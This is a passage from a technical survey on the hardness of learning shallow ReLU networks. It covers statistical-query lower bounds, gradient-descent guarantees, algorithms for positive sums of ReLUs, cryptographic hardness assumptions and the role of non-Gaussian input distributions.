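A different construction gives a much stronger bound. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, place 2p weight vectors at equal angles around a circle in a plane and alternate their output weights between +1 and −1. For p = 4 and ReLU nodes, this gives

F(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2

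Rotating the plane by 180/p degrees moves every node onto its neighbour, which has the opposite sign, so F changes sign. Around the circle, F is therefore a sum of waves with p, 3p, 5p and so on periods. A polynomial of degree below p has only waves with fewer than p periods, so its average product with F is zero.

The learner does not know which plane in d dimensions contains the weight vectors. Random planes are nearly perpendicular to each other, and Diakonikolas and colleagues find exponentially many planes, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. The correlation between two targets on such planes is at most about d^(−p/2). By a counting argument like the one above, a correlational learner that guarantees a small constant error on all teachers with k nodes needs either a query with tolerance d^(−Ω(k)) or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries. By the usual conversion from tolerance to sample size, it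 needs d^(Ω(k)) examples or exponential time.

The exponent is proportional to k instead of log k because the planar teacher hides all degrees below p with only 2p nodes, while the teacher of Goel and colleagues uses 2^p. With 16 nodes, the planar teacher hides every degree below eight and the other teacher every degree below four. With 1,024 nodes, these limits are 512 and ten.

The fastest known algorithm for learning sums of ReLUs with positive and negative weights takes time (dk/ε)^(O(k)), according to *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026). For a small fixed number of nodes k, this running time is polynomial in d whatever the signs of the weights.

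If the activation is a polynomial of degree below p, the alternating sum is zero for every input, leaving nothing to learn. For example, a network of squared nodes has no terms above degree two that could be hidden.

### Matching bounds for polynomials

Lower bounds of this kind do not show how well gradient descent performs. Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove both a convergence theorem and a lower bound for the problem of fitting the target function as well as the best polynomial of degree q. Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere. The student's hidden weights stay at their random starting values, and gradient descent trains only the output weights, which start at zero.

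The gradient for one output weight is the average of that node's output times the current error. On the sphere, the map from errors to these averages multiplies each harmonic polynomial (the sphere's counterpart of a Hermite polynomial) by a number that depends only on its degree, so each degree of the error shrinks at its own rate. For example, with sigmoid nodes and odd targets, degree q shrinks faster than degree ℓ > q by a factor of at least d^(Ω(ℓ−q)), so the student learns low degrees long before high ones.

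For odd targets and sigmoid nodes, or even targets and ReLU nodes, gradient descent comes within ε of the best degree-q polynomial, using d^(O(q)) · poly(1/ε) nodes and d^(O(q)) log(1/ε) steps. Vempala and Wilmes also build families of degree-q polynomials that a correlational learner cannot learn with fewer than d^(Ω(q)) queries at inverse-polynomial tolerance, although about q log d examples would in principle identify the polynomial. Gradient descent on random features is therefore as good as any correlational learner for this problem, up to the constant in the exponent.

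The convergence theorem also covers sigmoid teachers with output weights of either sign. If the output weights have total size a and the hidden weight vectors have length at most b, a student with a·d^(O(b log(ab/ε))) nodes reaches loss ε. This number is polynomial in d when a, b and ε are fixed, but the theorem applies to inputs of length one. Gaussian inputs are about √d times longer, so a unit weight vector on Gaussian inputs corresponds to b of about √d, and the number of nodes is no longer polynomial in d.

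The lower bound uses polynomials as targets rather than small networks. Goel and colleagues object that a superpolynomial bound of this kind needs targets too complicated to describe in polynomial length, and they use networks of polynomial size instead.

### Ways around the bound

The lower bounds for noiseless teachers apply only to correlational learners whose averages are inexact. A learner outside this description can do much better.

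With exact averages, a single query can identify the teacher. The query is q = Σ a_S f_S, summed over all teachers f_S in the family of Goel and colleagues, with a different coefficient a_S for each. Since the teachers are uncorrelated, the answer is the true teacher's coefficient times its known mean square. But the coefficients have to be extremely close together, so any realistic error hides which teacher is the true one. Theorems about gradient flow on the population loss assume exact gradients, so these bounds do not contradict them. Gradient flow still starts slowly, because at a random start the pull towards the planar teacher's hidden plane is of order d^(−(p−1)/2), or 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 1,000 and p = 10.

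Squaring the labels also defeats both constructions. For the planar teacher, a direct calculation gives

E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] = E[y²] · P

where P is the matrix that projects onto the hidden plane. If p stays fixed, about d examples are therefore enough to find the plane, instead of about d^(p/2). For the teacher of Goel and colleagues, the average of y²(xᵢ² − 1) is 2E[y²]/p if coordinate i belongs to S and zero otherwise. Gradient descent that uses a batch twice creates powers of the label by itself, and Chen and colleagues point out that a modified loss function can do the same. The teachers that defeat correlational learners need not be hard for these variants of gradient descent.

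Vempala and Wilmes noticed an obstacle to proving a lower bound for all statistical queries when labels are real-valued and noiseless. Any two planar teachers in a finite family give the same label with probability zero, so one example (x, y) determines which teacher produced it. If the teachers are numbered, a query can return the first binary digit of that teacher's number. The query's average is exactly 0 or 1, so an answer with an error of 0.1 still reveals the digit. Twenty such queries, one per digit, identify one teacher among a million. Each query may take enormous computation, which the statistical query model does not count, and a little noise in the labels makes the method fail.

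Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, overcame this obstacle by adding one more hidden layer. Any two of their networks agree on a sizeable share of the inputs, so a single example no longer identifies the teacher. They prove that no statistical query algorithm can learn such networks to inverse-polynomial error with polynomially many queries of inverse-polynomial tolerance.

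Methods that treat each noiseless example as an exact equation are outside the model. One is lattice basis reduction, a technique from cryptanalysis that researchers have applied to learning problems with continuous inputs. To rule out such methods, a proof has to assume that some cryptographic problem is hard. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves, under standard assumptions of this kind, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every two-layer ReLU network on Gaussian inputs if the labels carry a small amount of Gaussian noise. The networks in this result have biases and output weights of both signs. The question is open for networks without biases.

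### Only positive output weights

When all output weights are positive, the degree-two matrix E[y(xxᵀ − I)] is a positive multiple of Σ bⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ, whose terms cannot cancel. The algorithm in the 2020 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues estimates this matrix and takes its top k eigenvectors, whose span comes close to every teacher vector with a substantial weight. It then tries all networks on a fine grid inside that k-dimensional space. The search takes time (k/ε)^(O(k²)), which for five nodes and ε = 0.1 is about 3 × 10⁴² steps even if the constant in the exponent is one.

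The algorithm uses only correlational queries. If k grows with d, but no faster than about √(log d), learners restricted to such queries can learn positive sums in polynomial time but not mixed ones.

Later work attacked the dependence on k and ε. As recently as 2022, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues listed positive sums of ReLUs as an open problem. In 2026 two papers solved it, the one by Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues and Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*. Of two earlier papers by Diakonikolas and Kane, the first made the running time quasi-polynomial in k (its exponent grows only like log² k), and the second made it polynomial in k but exponential in 1/ε. The bounds compare as follows:

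| Algorithm | Running time |
|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(k²)) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(log² k)) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane (2025) | poly(d, k) · 2^(poly(1/ε)) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |
| Zheng (2026) | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |

Here "poly" stands for some polynomial. Neither 2026 result assumes anything about the angles between the teacher's vectors, whereas earlier methods that recover the vectors themselves slow down as the vectors approach linear dependence.

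### From rough directions to a fitted network

The 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues first estimates the average of yx, which equals g = ½Σ bⱼvⱼ, and subtracts g·x from the labels. This leaves ½Σ bⱼ|vⱼ·x|. Reversing any vⱼ doesn't change this sum, so the algorithm only needs to find the line through each vⱼ. Reversed nodes therefore don't affect this algorithm, although they cause spurious minima for gradient descent even when the output weights are positive.

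To find the lines, the algorithm uses Hermite moments of high degree. The average of the label times the Hermite table of degree 2q + 2 is proportional to Σ bⱼvⱼ^⊗(2q+2). Contracting all but two of the indices with a probe vector u gives the matrix

Σ bⱼ (vⱼ·u)^(2q) vⱼvⱼᵀ

The power 2q exaggerates small differences in overlap. Suppose two teacher vectors of equal weight are 60 degrees apart and have inner products 0.3 and 0.2 with u. At 2q = 2, the first counts 2.25 times as much as the second. At 2q = 20, it counts about 3,300 times as much, and the top eigenvector points almost exactly along it. A random probe favours any given vector (or a tight cluster around it) often enough that polynomially many probes find them all.

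With random unit probes, the signal is too small to distinguish from noise using polynomially many examples. It is of order k^(−q), because a probe's overlap with a given vector is only about 1/√k and the exponent q has to grow like log(k/ε). Longer Gaussian probes give a larger signal but add error terms with factors of u·u, which is about d for a real Gaussian vector. Diakonikolas and colleagues use complex probes u = r + is, with r and s independent and Gaussian. Then u·u = |r|² − |s|² + 2i r·s, and the large parts of |r|² and |s|² cancel, leaving a value of order √d. They also compute the contraction without writing out the full table, which would have 10²⁰ entries for d = 100 and degree ten.

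The result is a list of polynomial length. For each teacher vector with a non-negligible weight, the list contains an entry within about 8 degrees of the line through that vector. It also contains many useless entries.

The next stage refines the list. For an entry v, the algorithm keeps each example with probability exp(−(γ⁻² − 1)(v·x)²/2), where γ is small. This favours inputs nearly perpendicular to v and keeps a fraction γ of all examples. Rescaling the kept inputs along v makes them standard Gaussian again, and their labels still come from a positive sum of ReLUs. The new teacher vectors point almost along the parts of the old ones perpendicular to v, so another direction search on these examples finds the directions in which to turn v. Each round shrinks the angles by a constant factor, so about log(k/ε) rounds are enough.

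Each round also produces many bad candidates. To test a candidate v, the algorithm averages the label times a Hermite polynomial of v·x of high even degree q, and divides by the ReLU's coefficient. The result is Σ bⱼ cos^q θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between v and the line of vⱼ. At degree 200, a node 5 degrees away still contributes 47% of its weight, and a node 30 degrees away contributes 3 × 10⁻¹³ of it. The algorithm discards candidates with a low score and keeps only well-separated ones from the rest. At most k remain, because two candidates near the same teacher vector are near each other.

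Finally, a convex least-squares problem fits non-negative coefficients to the functions |v·x| for the surviving vectors v. The output is a linear function plus at most k absolute values. It has low prediction error but does not fully recover the nodes, because one surviving vector may represent several teacher vectors that lie close together, and the fit does not determine which way each node points.

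Zheng follows a similar plan but searches for directions differently, drawing the probes one after another. Each new probe is more likely to land where it overlaps strongly with the nodes favoured by the earlier probes, so the sequence singles out one node or a tight cluster. If the output weights add up to at most one, the search finds a node with weight b with probability at least b/3, and the algorithm discards candidates that it finds too rarely. The final network has only positive output weights and at most k + min(k, d) ReLU nodes.

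Zheng also allows labels that no positive network fits. The extra error is then at most ε plus a term of order k³ times a power of log(k/ε) times the squared error of the best positive network against the average label. With 20 nodes, k³ alone is 8,000, so this guarantee is useful only when the best positive network fits very well.

### What plain gradient descent can do

Neither algorithm is plain gradient descent. Diakonikolas and colleagues call their refinement "gradient descent-like" because it takes small steps on the sphere, but the step directions come from eigenvectors of high-degree moments instead of the gradient of the squared loss. Both algorithms also discard examples, keep lists of candidates and fit the output weights separately.

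No theorem shows that gradient descent on the squared loss learns networks with both positive and negative output weights. A student with as many nodes as the teacher can get stuck at a spurious local minimum even when the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and all output weights are positive, so such a theorem would probably need the student to have more nodes than the teacher. The known guarantees for wider students require a good initialization, orthogonal teacher vectors, or extra steps in the algorithm.

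No theorem shows that gradient descent fails on positive sums, either. The 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs only correlational queries, so positive sums are easy for the class of learners that the lower bounds cover. To prove that gradient descent fails on them, one would have to use something more specific about its path than the fact that it uses only averages.

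## The same networks with inputs that are not Gaussian

With Gaussian inputs, a single ReLU neuron learns another one from almost every starting point, but on a badly chosen data set, the loss of one neuron can have exponentially many local minima. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved this in 1996 under conditions on the activation and the loss that exclude the ReLU. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2015) extended the result to the ReLU and showed that almost all of these minima can be poor.

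### One neuron on a fixed data set

The construction starts with one input dimension and two examples, the input ½ with label 0.1 and the input −1 with label 1. When gradient descent with small steps trains a student σ(wx) on them, w never changes sign. If w starts positive, the student is active only on the first example, and w converges to 0.2. The student then fits the first example but outputs 0 on the second, so its mean squared error is ½. If w starts negative, the student is active only on the second example, and w converges to −1, with an error of 0.005.

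If we copy the two examples onto each of d coordinate axes, each example involves only one weight. The error is then the average of d separate one-dimensional errors, and each of the 2^d combinations of good and bad minima is a local minimum. A random start is on the bad side along about half of the axes, which gives an error near ¼. The chance of starting in a region whose lowest error is ⅛ or less is at most e^(−d/16), which is below 10⁻²⁷ for d = 1,000.

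No single neuron produces these labels exactly, but a pair does, one with all weights equal to −1 and the other with all weights equal to 0.2. The failure is therefore partly due to limited capacity, which a few more nodes fix. Each axis and sign needs one node whose weight and output weight both start with the right sign. A given node meets this condition with probability ¼, so a student with n nodes starts in a region that contains a global minimum with probability at least 1 − 2d(¾)^n. For d = 1,000, 43 nodes make this probability at least 99%. Safran and Shamir stress that the result describes the landscape and does not prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum.

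### Hardness for arbitrary inputs

On other data sets, every efficient algorithm fails if standard conjectures hold. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the single ReLU that best fits given data is NP-hard, even approximately. The problem takes polynomial time if one ReLU generated the labels, but fitting two ReLUs is NP-hard even when two ReLUs generated them.

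These results concern a learner that must output a network of the prescribed form. To rule out learners that may output anything, including a much wider student, theorists use intersections of halfspaces. A halfspace is the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality, and an intersection of k halfspaces is the set of inputs that satisfy k such inequalities at once. Small ReLU networks can represent these sets. If x has entries 0 or 1 and the inequality is z ≥ 0 for an integer-valued linear function z of x, then σ(z + 1) − σ(z) is 1 where the inequality holds and 0 where it fails. A two-layer network with 2k nodes can add up k such terms. The sum is k if x is in the intersection and less than k otherwise. Livni and colleagues used this link in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014).

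The argument that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn comes from cryptography. In a public-key system anyone can encrypt a bit, so anyone can produce unlimited examples of the form (ciphertext, bit). The decryption function maps each ciphertext to its bit. An algorithm that learned this function well enough to beat guessing on fresh ciphertexts would break the system. In *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov applied this argument to two cryptosystems by Regev.

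Regev's decryption functions contain parities, so no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces can compute them. Klivans and Sherstov get around this by choosing an input distribution in which part of the computation is already done. On that distribution, an intersection of N^ε halfspaces in N dimensions is enough to compute the functions, for any fixed ε > 0. The hard inputs are therefore encodings of ciphertexts, which are very far from Gaussian.

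They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm solves a certain lattice problem. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of n basis vectors, and the problem is to find its shortest non-zero vector when that vector is shorter than every non-parallel one by a factor of about n^1.5. A polynomial-time learner for the intersections would give such an algorithm.

*Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) reduced the number of halfspaces needed for a hardness result from N^ε to any number that grows faster than log log N. The inputs are Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, along which they fall into thin slabs with alternating labels. The distribution along this direction has the same low moments as a Gaussian, so simple averages do not reveal the direction. Quadratic inequalities separate the slabs, and these inequalities become linear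 when products of pairs of coordinates are the inputs. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of even two halfspaces under arbitrary inputs, and nobody has evidence that none exists.

### Which assumptions survived 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. This also refutes a stronger hypothesis, Gap-ETH, so the lower bounds on training time that *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) derives from Gap-ETH no longer have a proof. The paper's other lower bounds assume that approximating the densest small subgraph of a graph takes more than subexponential time. This assumption concerns a different problem, but it resembles the refuted hypotheses and now looks less safe.

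The NP-hardness results still hold because they assume only P ≠ NP. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's result that more than about log N halfspaces are hard to learn also holds. It assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify random logic formulas as unsatisfiable, and a slightly subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not provide such an algorithm.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in time n^(O(log n)). Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the algorithm exploits extra algebraic structure that cryptographers build into lattices for efficiency. Klivans and Sherstov assume hardness only for general lattices, without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic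 found no better attack on unstructured lattice systems, and that Anthropic's other results strengthen the foundations of those systems. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson expects cryptography to fall back on the unstructured problems.

Tiegel's assumption is at greater risk of being refuted, because it excludes every quantum algorithm that runs in time 2^(o(n)). Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives a classical algorithm that runs in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) for learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations modulo q when each equation has a small error. It applies when the errors are smaller than any power of n, or when q grows faster than any power of n. Neither case covers the system that Klivans and Sherstov use, where q is about n² and the errors grow as a power of n. If someone extended such a running time to general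 lattices, Tiegel's weaker variant could still hold. It assumes only that no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−δ)), and it still rules out learning more than (log N)^δ halfspaces.

### A good teacher or good inputs alone

In worst-case theorems, an adversary chooses both the teacher and the inputs. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, asked whether fixing only one of them is enough to make learning tractable.

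Suppose a teacher network sums ReLU units and caps the sum at 1, and its weight vectors are the linearly independent columns of a matrix W*. Any other teacher W of this kind satisfies W = MᵀW* for some invertible matrix M, so W gives the input x the same label that W* gives Mx. Now suppose an algorithm's predictions do not change when all inputs are multiplied by an invertible matrix. If it learned W* under every input distribution, it would also learn every W, which would contradict the hardness of learning intersections of halfspaces. So for any W*, the algorithm fails under some input distribution.

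This theorem does not cover plain gradient descent, whose predictions are unchanged only by rotations of the inputs. The theorem does apply if the data is first whitened, meaning that a linear map turns the covariance into the identity. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) proves hardness for all algorithms on two-layer networks with random weights.

For good inputs with a bad teacher, Shamir uses periodic targets, which also defeat a single neuron. Let the teacher be cos(2πv·x), the student cos(2πw·x), and the inputs standard Gaussian. The mean squared error is

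1 + ½e^(−8π²|w|²) + ½e^(−8π²|v|²) − e^(−2π²|w−v|²) − e^(−2π²|w+v|²)

This landscape has no spurious minimum, since its only stationary points are a maximum at w = 0 and the two solutions w = v and w = −v. But at distance one from v, the term that pulls the student toward v is only about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and it shrinks further with the square of the distance. Shamir proves that the gradient is similarly uninformative for any student architecture and for many smooth input distributions, including mixtures of Gaussians.

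A guarantee therefore needs conditions on both the input distribution and the teacher's weights. According to *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023), the earlier hardness results for fixed input distributions did not cover teachers with non-degenerate weights, so they do not contradict the positive theorems on Gaussian inputs.

### Inputs that make learning easier

Some departures from the standard Gaussian help. Suppose only that x and −x are equally likely. Since σ(z) = ½z + ½|z| and the average of |v·x|x is zero by symmetry, a single ReLU teacher satisfies

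E[yx] = ½Cv

where C = E[xxᵀ]. If C is invertible, linear regression gives exactly ½v, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

Gradient descent on a ReLU student can still fail on such inputs, much as it does in Yehudai and Shamir's example with one input on each coordinate axis. Suppose the inputs are the 2d points ±eⱼ and all teacher weights are one. If the student's jth weight is negative, the example −eⱼ, which has label zero, shrinks it towards zero, but with small steps never makes it positive. About half of the weights therefore end at zero.

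Changing the input distribution helps more when the network has to find a hidden direction. The target y = z³ − 3z with z = v·x has information exponent 3, because the linear parts of z³ and −3z cancel when z is a standard Gaussian. They no longer cancel if z has a different variance, a non-zero mean or a different shape.

Take Gaussian inputs with covariance I + κuuᵀ, which have extra variance κ along one unit vector u, the spike. Let α = u·v measure how well the spike lines up with the target. The variance of z is then 1 + κα², and

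E[yx] = 3κα² (v + καu)

For α = 0 this is zero and the search is as slow as before. For any fixed α ≠ 0, the average of yx has a constant length and points partly along v, so order d examples are enough. The table gives the length of this average for d = 1,000, after subtracting the mean of x. In the last three rows, the example count is the number at which the sampling noise in the average is as long as the signal, which gives an overlap with v of about 0.6 to 0.7. In the first two rows, it is the d² for online SGD, without constants.

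| Inputs | Length of the average | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Spike with κ = 3, perpendicular to v | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Spike with κ = 3 and α = 0.3 | 1.24 | 8,500 |
| Mean shifted so that v·x averages 0.5 | 0.75 | 20,000 |
| Random directions, lengths 0.8√d or 1.2√d equally often | 0.60 | 43,000 |

A spike in a random direction has α of about 1/√d, so it hardly helps unless κ grows with d. Some analyses first rescale the inputs by an estimate of their covariance. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) studies ordinary SGD without this rescaling.

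*Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that when the mean of the inputs is shifted, the number of examples needed grows linearly with d for any link function with bounded slope, whatever its information and generative exponents. This matters most for targets with a high generative exponent, such as z²e^(−z²). A shift by m replaces the link function σ(z) with σ(m + z), whose linear part is non-zero for almost every m.

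Shifted means also help gradient descent learn parities. If the entries of x are independent and ±1 with means m₁, m₂ and m₃, the average of x₁x₂x₃(x₁ − m₁) is (1 − m₁²)m₂m₃. This is zero when the means are all zero and 0.19 when they are all 0.5. The hardest cases of the Gaussian theory therefore depend on an exact balance that real data are unlikely to have.

The last row of the table covers inputs that are rotationally symmetric but not Gaussian. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) treats such inputs with spherical harmonics instead of Hermite polynomials. Expanding the target separately at each input length r reveals a linear part, which is 3r(r²/(d + 2) − 1) times the cosine of the angle between x and v. For Gaussian inputs, r is so close to √d that this part is small, and its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

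### Which steps of the Gaussian proofs fail

**Closed-form potentials.** The formula for two ReLU nodes extends to any rotationally symmetric input distribution. The projection of the input x onto the plane of w and v still has a uniformly random direction, independent of its length, so the potential is the Gaussian one multiplied by E|x|²/d. The population loss of a ReLU network without biases is multiplied by the same constant, so it has the same critical points, including the saddles for two nodes and the spurious minima for six.

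If the entries of x are independent and equal to ±1, the potential depends on more than the vectors' lengths and the angle between them. The axes e₁ and e₂ have potential ¼. The vectors (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 are also perpendicular unit vectors, but their potential is zero, because for every input either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ is zero. With Gaussian inputs, both pairs have potential 0.16.

**Rotation symmetry.** Li and colleagues could reduce the two-node problem to three dimensions because, with Gaussian inputs, the teacher's contribution to a student node's gradient is a combination of the teacher's weight vectors and the student node's own. This can fail with ±1 inputs. For the teacher node e₁ and a student node with weights (1, 2, ½), the average of σ′(w·x)σ(x₁)x is (¼, ¼, 0), which is not a combination of the two weight vectors. The student can therefore move in directions unrelated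 to the target. Some lower bounds need less symmetry. The cancelling teachers of Goel and colleagues have zero correlation with low-degree polynomials under any input distribution that stays the same when any one coordinate changes sign.

With ±1 inputs, Hermite polynomials of different degree can fail to be orthogonal, so terms of different degree in the loss mix by an amount that depends on v. For the cubic target, the average of yxᵢ is −2vᵢ³. If v lies along a coordinate axis, then v·x is ±1, the target equals −2v·x, and order d examples suffice. If all entries of v have equal size, the vector of these averages has length 2/d, and online SGD faces roughly the same search as with Gaussian inputs.
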